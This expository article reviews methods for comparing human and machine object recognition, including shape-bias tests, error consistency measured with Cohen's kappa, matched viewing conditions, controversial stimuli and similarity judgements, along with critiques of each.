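No model in the 2021 comparison matched people's shape bias, but later ones did. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) lists a shape-bias score of 87% for a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters and 99% for Imagen, an image generator that other researchers turned into a classifier. People score 96%. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes an attempt to increase shape bias through training that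 imitates how human eyesight develops.

### Objections to the images and the score

Many cue-conflict images do not clearly show both a shape and a texture, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. This makes a shape bias of 99% harder to interpret. In an image of a keyboard with elephant texture, the texture hides the keys. In other images, outlines from the texture picture remain after the repainting, so the "texture" includes some shape.

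They asked 88 people to identify either the shape or the texture in such images and measured how well the answers agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but 0.29 for textures. Part of people's 95.9% may therefore reflect textures they couldn't make out. People had recognised almost all the original texture pictures, so the repainting probably made the textures hard to recognise.

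Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a model names either the shape or the texture. A model that names the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. A model's shape bias can also rise without the model getting better at recognizing shapes, if it recognizes fewer textures. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* therefore recommends reporting accuracy alongside shape bias.

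The measured shape bias also depends on which labels the test allows. Suppose a network ranks "rabbit" first for an image, then "cat", then "dog". If the test allows only "cat" and "dog", the network's answer is counted as "cat", even though it ranked "rabbit" higher. Kim and colleagues tested the same convolutional networks, trained on ImageNet, on the same cue-conflict images both ways. With all labels available, the networks' answers matched the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. With a restricted set, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, the shape bias, or the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers, is about 16% in the first case and 40% in the second.

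Kim and colleagues instead show shape and texture in separate images and score a model on each cue by how highly it ranks the right label. If the right label comes first, second and tenth for three images, the score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/10) / 3, or 0.53. This measures how sensitive a model is to each cue, not just which one it relies on more. But the shape images show objects such as clocks and the texture images show things such as strawberries, so a difference between a model's two scores may partly be due to the different categories.

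Another objection is that style transfer covers the whole picture with texture, including the area around the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a version of the test that removes the texture outside the object's outline. This change increased the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images would have increased it on the standard test. If removing the background texture can raise the score as much as retraining the network, a higher score is poor evidence that a network represents shape better.

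The most direct challenge comes from Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They suppressed shape, texture or colour and measured how much recognition worsened, instead of making two cues compete. They conclude that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape, such as the form of an ear, and that newer designs and training methods reduce this reliance.

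Their result and the original one are compatible, because a network that prefers texture when the cues conflict may still depend on local shape in ordinary photographs. Accordingly, *The Shape of Events* (2026) claims only a shift in preference for its training method, which moved networks' answers on the cue-conflict test close to people's.

### Measuring whether errors coincide

Shape bias compares two cues that researchers chose in advance. A more general approach tests whether people and machines get the same images wrong. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) call this error consistency in *Beyond accuracy*.

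Suppose two observers each classify 100 images and get 80 right. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the images and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They therefore agree on 68%, in the sense of both being right or both being wrong, without having anything in common. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, removes this expected agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

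The result depends on how many of the 20 errors the two observers share:

| Shared errors | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 |
| 12 | 84% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 100% | 1 |

The average κ on the cue-conflict images was 0.331 between two people, 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, and 0.080 between a person and AlexNet, a much less accurate network. Convolutional networks agreed with each other far more than people did, with κ as high as 0.793 between two networks of different designs and depths.

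The 2021 comparison found more human-like errors in some models trained on very large datasets. On sketches, the errors of CLIP and a network trained on 940 million images were almost as consistent with people's errors as people's were with each other's. On 12 of the 17 image sets, however, a large gap in consistency remained, even where models were more accurate than people. More accurate models did not always make more human-like errors. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, was more accurate than people overall but had low error consistency with them.

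More recent results are similar for most models. *LAION-C* (2025), a test with new kinds of distortion, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models and people. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that people were more consistent with each other than with almost any model. One person's misclassification of a distorted image predicted another person's response better than any model's response did.

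A few commercial models now match human consistency on one set of images. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes from the 2018 study. The average κ between two people was 0.489. Thirty-four models were more accurate than people, but only four of those had a κ of at least 0.489. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, at 0.59. These values are imprecise because there were only 80 images, and Athreya and Malladi claim only that the best models equal human consistency. κ also varied widely between pairs of people, from 0.15 to 0.81.

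A model that rarely errs can't share many errors with people, so its accuracy limits its κ. Athreya and Malladi treat the two as independent. The people in this test were right 71.9% of the time. If a model is right 90% of the time, the agreement expected by chance is 67.5%. Even if people had also failed on every image the model got wrong, agreement would be only 81.9%, which gives a κ of 0.44, below 0.489. Some of the 30 accurate models that fell short may therefore have done so because of their high accuracy.

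Values of κ are also hard to compare between studies. Wolff and colleagues report an average of 0.43 between people over all 17 image sets, compared with 0.331 for cue-conflict images alone. A model's score is therefore hard to interpret without the human score for the same images.

And κ records only whether an answer was right, so calling a cat a dog counts the same as calling it a truck. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) adds a finer measure, which compares a model's probabilities with the whole spread of people's answers. If 70% of people say "cat" and 30% say "dog", the score is

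−(0.7 ln q_cat + 0.3 ln q_dog)

where q_cat and q_dog are the model's probabilities, and lower is better. A model that is 99% sure of "cat" scores 1.39, while one that gives 70% and 30% scores 0.61. Both would say "cat", and κ would treat them alike.

### Matching the conditions

Some differences between human and machine results come from the test rather than from the observers. Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does in a particular test. Someone who can't read a sign at 200 metres may still know how to read. In 2020 Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons of people and machines. An observer's errors can reflect a lack of time, sharp vision or suitable answer options rather than a different way of recognising objects.

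How much differences in test conditions matter depends on the purpose of the comparison. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) distinguishes comparisons that measure whether a machine has reached human accuracy from those that investigate which aspects of perception humans and machines share. An airport that wants to know whether software or a guard finds more knives should test both under working conditions. To find out whether they recognise knives in the same way, a researcher has to remove differences in those conditions first.

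Viewing time is one such difference. In the 2021 comparison, people saw each image for 0.2 seconds, followed by noise that limits further processing in the brain. Geirhos and colleagues chose this because most of their networks process an image in a single pass. The finding that the best models beat people therefore applies to brief viewing, and people might do better with more time. The same caution applies to the silhouettes, because people saw them only briefly, while the commercial models faced no comparable limit.

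Giving people unlimited viewing time wouldn't necessarily make the comparison better. Wolff and colleagues expect that with more time, people would make so few errors that many would come from lapses of attention. Error consistency would then fall, even if people still recognised objects in the same way.

Image resolution has caused a more serious misunderstanding. When researchers first tested Imagen, it had the highest error consistency of any model, and they suggested that learning to generate images might have made it more human-like. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it. They blurred the input to a CLIP model, which doesn't generate images.

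| Observer | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| CLIP, full resolution | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| CLIP, shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| CLIP, blurred | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

Without any retraining, CLIP overtook Imagen on error consistency, so learning to generate images isn't needed to explain Imagen's score.

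Human eyesight may explain the improvement. The images in the human experiments were about 5.6 centimetres wide and more than a metre away, so people couldn't see the finest detail at a glance, while the network could use all of it. The researchers chose the strength of the blur by its results on the benchmark, which could have exaggerated the gain. But when they used a filter based on 1979 measurements of human contrast sensitivity, error consistency was still 0.365. Part of the gain may also come from CLIP's lower accuracy, which now equals people's and so allows a higher κ.

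The answer options can also create differences between people and networks. People in these experiments choose from 16 categories, but an ImageNet network spreads its probability over 1,000, including many breeds of dog. Suppose it gives 0.5% to each of 100 breeds and 3% to each of two kinds of elephant. "Dog" wins by 50% to 6% if the researcher adds up the probabilities, but "elephant" wins by 3% to 0.5% if the researcher averages them. Geirhos and colleagues use the average. This makes sense because ImageNet contains far more dogs than elephants, whereas the test contains equal numbers of both, and averaging corrects for the network's resulting bias toward dogs. A researcher who added up the probabilities might overestimate how often the network mistakes other things for dogs.

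Instructions matter for a similar reason. A person asked to name the material of the elephant-skinned cat might well answer "elephant skin" and appear to have a texture bias. The 2018 experiment used neutral wording to avoid steering people toward either shape or texture. Older networks such as ResNet-50 can't take instructions, but vision-language models can, and the wording can give them an advantage. Athreya and Malladi, for example, told the models in the prompt that the image was a black silhouette.

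Prior experience is the hardest condition to match. Most adults have seen thousands of drawings and silhouettes, while a network trained on ImageNet has seen mainly photographs. In the 2018 study, networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings. Geirhos and colleagues recognised that unfamiliarity could explain this, which is one reason they made cue-conflict images that look more like photographs. Newer models often raise the opposite problem, because they may have seen similar images in training. CLIP learned from 400 million images from the web, and it probably saw many more greyscale and low-contrast pictures than an ImageNet network did. Models trained after 2018 may even have seen the published test images. A model could then score well because the images are familiar, yet still differ from people on new ones.

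The choice of images can also favour one side. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) re-examines an experiment in which Ullman and others cropped or shrunk photographs step by step until most people could no longer recognise the object. At the last step, the share of people who recognised it fell by 0.71 on average, compared with a fall of only 0.14 for machines on the same pictures. Ullman and others concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models lacked.

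But they had selected the pictures at the point where people's recognition failed. Suppose a person needs an image at least 20 pixels wide and a machine needs 26. If the image shrinks from 20 to 18 pixels, the person starts to fail, but the machine shows no drop because it fails at both sizes. If the image shrinks from 26 to 24 pixels, only the machine shows a drop. When researchers instead searched for the point where the machine's own recognition failed, the machine showed a large drop too. The original difference came largely from selecting the pictures at people's limit.

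### Images on which two models disagree

Even under matched conditions, ordinary photographs are an inefficient way to decide which of two models is more like people. A photograph helps only if the models give different answers to it. Suppose two models disagree on 2% of photographs. If a researcher collects human answers to 1,000 photographs, only 20 of the photographs will help to choose between the models. If people side with one model on 12 of those and with the other on 8, the difference could easily be due to chance.

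*Controversial stimuli* (2019) proposes making images on which the models are certain to disagree. A program starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until model A classifies the image as one thing and model B as another. One way to write the goal is

make the smaller of p_A(cat | x) and p_B(dog | x) as large as possible

where p_A and p_B are the two models' probabilities for image x. Using the smaller value prevents the program from satisfying only one model. Every image then provides evidence, because a person who says "cat" contradicts model B, one who says "dog" contradicts model A, and one who says "truck" contradicts both.

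To make an adversarial image, researchers must know the right answer in advance, usually by assuming that a slight alteration doesn't change people's answer. Controversial images don't require this assumption because people give their answers afterwards, so researchers can test images that look nothing like the original photographs.

Losing such a contest is evidence against a model, but the winner isn't necessarily a good model of people. Some contests have no single winner, and the experiment with 1,008 such images produced a four-way tie. As with noisy metamers, a disagreement over strange synthetic images may also have little to do with errors on ordinary ones.

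### Does predicting people's answers show a shared mechanism?

Bowers and others argue in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2022) that even if a model passed all these tests and predicted people's answers to every picture in a benchmark, this wouldn't show that it recognises objects as people do. If every cat in the benchmark has both the outline and the fur of a cat, a network that uses only the fur can predict the answers of people who use only the outline. To find out which cue the network uses, researchers have to vary one while holding the other constant.

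*Beyond accuracy* makes the same point with two computer programs, quicksort and mergesort, which put any list into the same order by different steps. Identical output, including identical errors, is therefore necessary but not sufficient for two systems to share a strategy.

The study also gives a real example of misleading predictions. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections inspired by the brain, led a benchmark that includes predicting the activity of neurons in monkeys, and its developers called it the best current model of the brain's main object-recognition pathway. Despite this success at predicting neural activity, its error consistency with people was 0.066, no better than ResNet-50's 0.068. The two networks had an error consistency of 0.711 with each other.

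There is also a reasonable case for deep networks as models of human vision. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains that they are the only models that start from images and reach human accuracy on tests such as ImageNet, and that networks trained for such tasks are the best available predictors of neural activity. A theory of vision that can't process a photograph makes no prediction about it. One network's failure also counts only against that network, and researchers can use the failure to build a better one.

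*Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023), a reply to Bowers and others, looks for the solution in the data and the learning algorithms. The 2021 comparison supports the emphasis on data. Two networks of the same design, one trained on ordinary images and the other on stylised ones, were much less consistent with each other than two networks of different designs trained on the same images. However, CLIP shows that the quantity of data and the labels are not all that matters. Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with CLIP's labels did not make it more robust.

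The two positions concern different questions. Better data may produce models whose answers match people's more closely, but Bowers and others doubt that matching answers identify the mechanism, and that doubt applies to improved models too. Controlled experiments can reduce it. For example, the cue-conflict test, despite its faults, revealed a difference between models and people that was not visible in accuracy on ordinary photographs.

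### Matching judgements of similarity

Naming an object reveals little about how an observer relates it to other objects. In a common test of these relations, a person sees three pictures, such as a cat, a dog and a car, and picks the odd one out. For a model, researchers measure the similarity between the feature vectors of each pair and take the picture outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. If the similarity is 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.1 for cat and car, and 0.2 for dog and car, that picture is the car.

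Athreya and Malladi ran this test with 500 sets of three objects. CLIP agreed with people's usual choice 49.8% of the time, the most of any encoder. Guessing would give about 33%, and people's choices agree 86.3% of the time when researchers repeat the test. Ten of the 23 commercial models did better than CLIP. None of the seven open vision-language models beat the 39% a model would get by always choosing the same position, although encoders like the ones inside them did better on their own. The language models apparently failed to use information that the encoders supplied.

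Researchers can also train a model to agree with such judgements. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), led by Muttenthaler, aims for agreement at several levels, since people can group a cat with a dog as animals and also tell two breeds of dog apart. In Colin and colleagues' study, agreement about broad categories was associated with more readable features, but agreement about finer distinctions was not.

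If a model trained on some judgements also predicts people's judgements of new objects, it has learned something general about how people group things. That could help an image search return what a person would call similar. But the model may not be human-like in other ways. In Athreya and Malladi's tests, DINOv2 was the best encoder at judging which colours looked alike but only average at judging objects, and the correlations between models' rankings on different tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62.

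Agreement also doesn't show why the model groups the cat with the dog. It might use their fur, their four legs or the living rooms in the background, and the car would be the odd one out in all three cases. A better test would use an ordinary cat, an elephant and the cat with elephant skin. A model that pairs the two cats is probably using shape, and one that pairs the elephant with the elephant-skinned cat is probably using texture.
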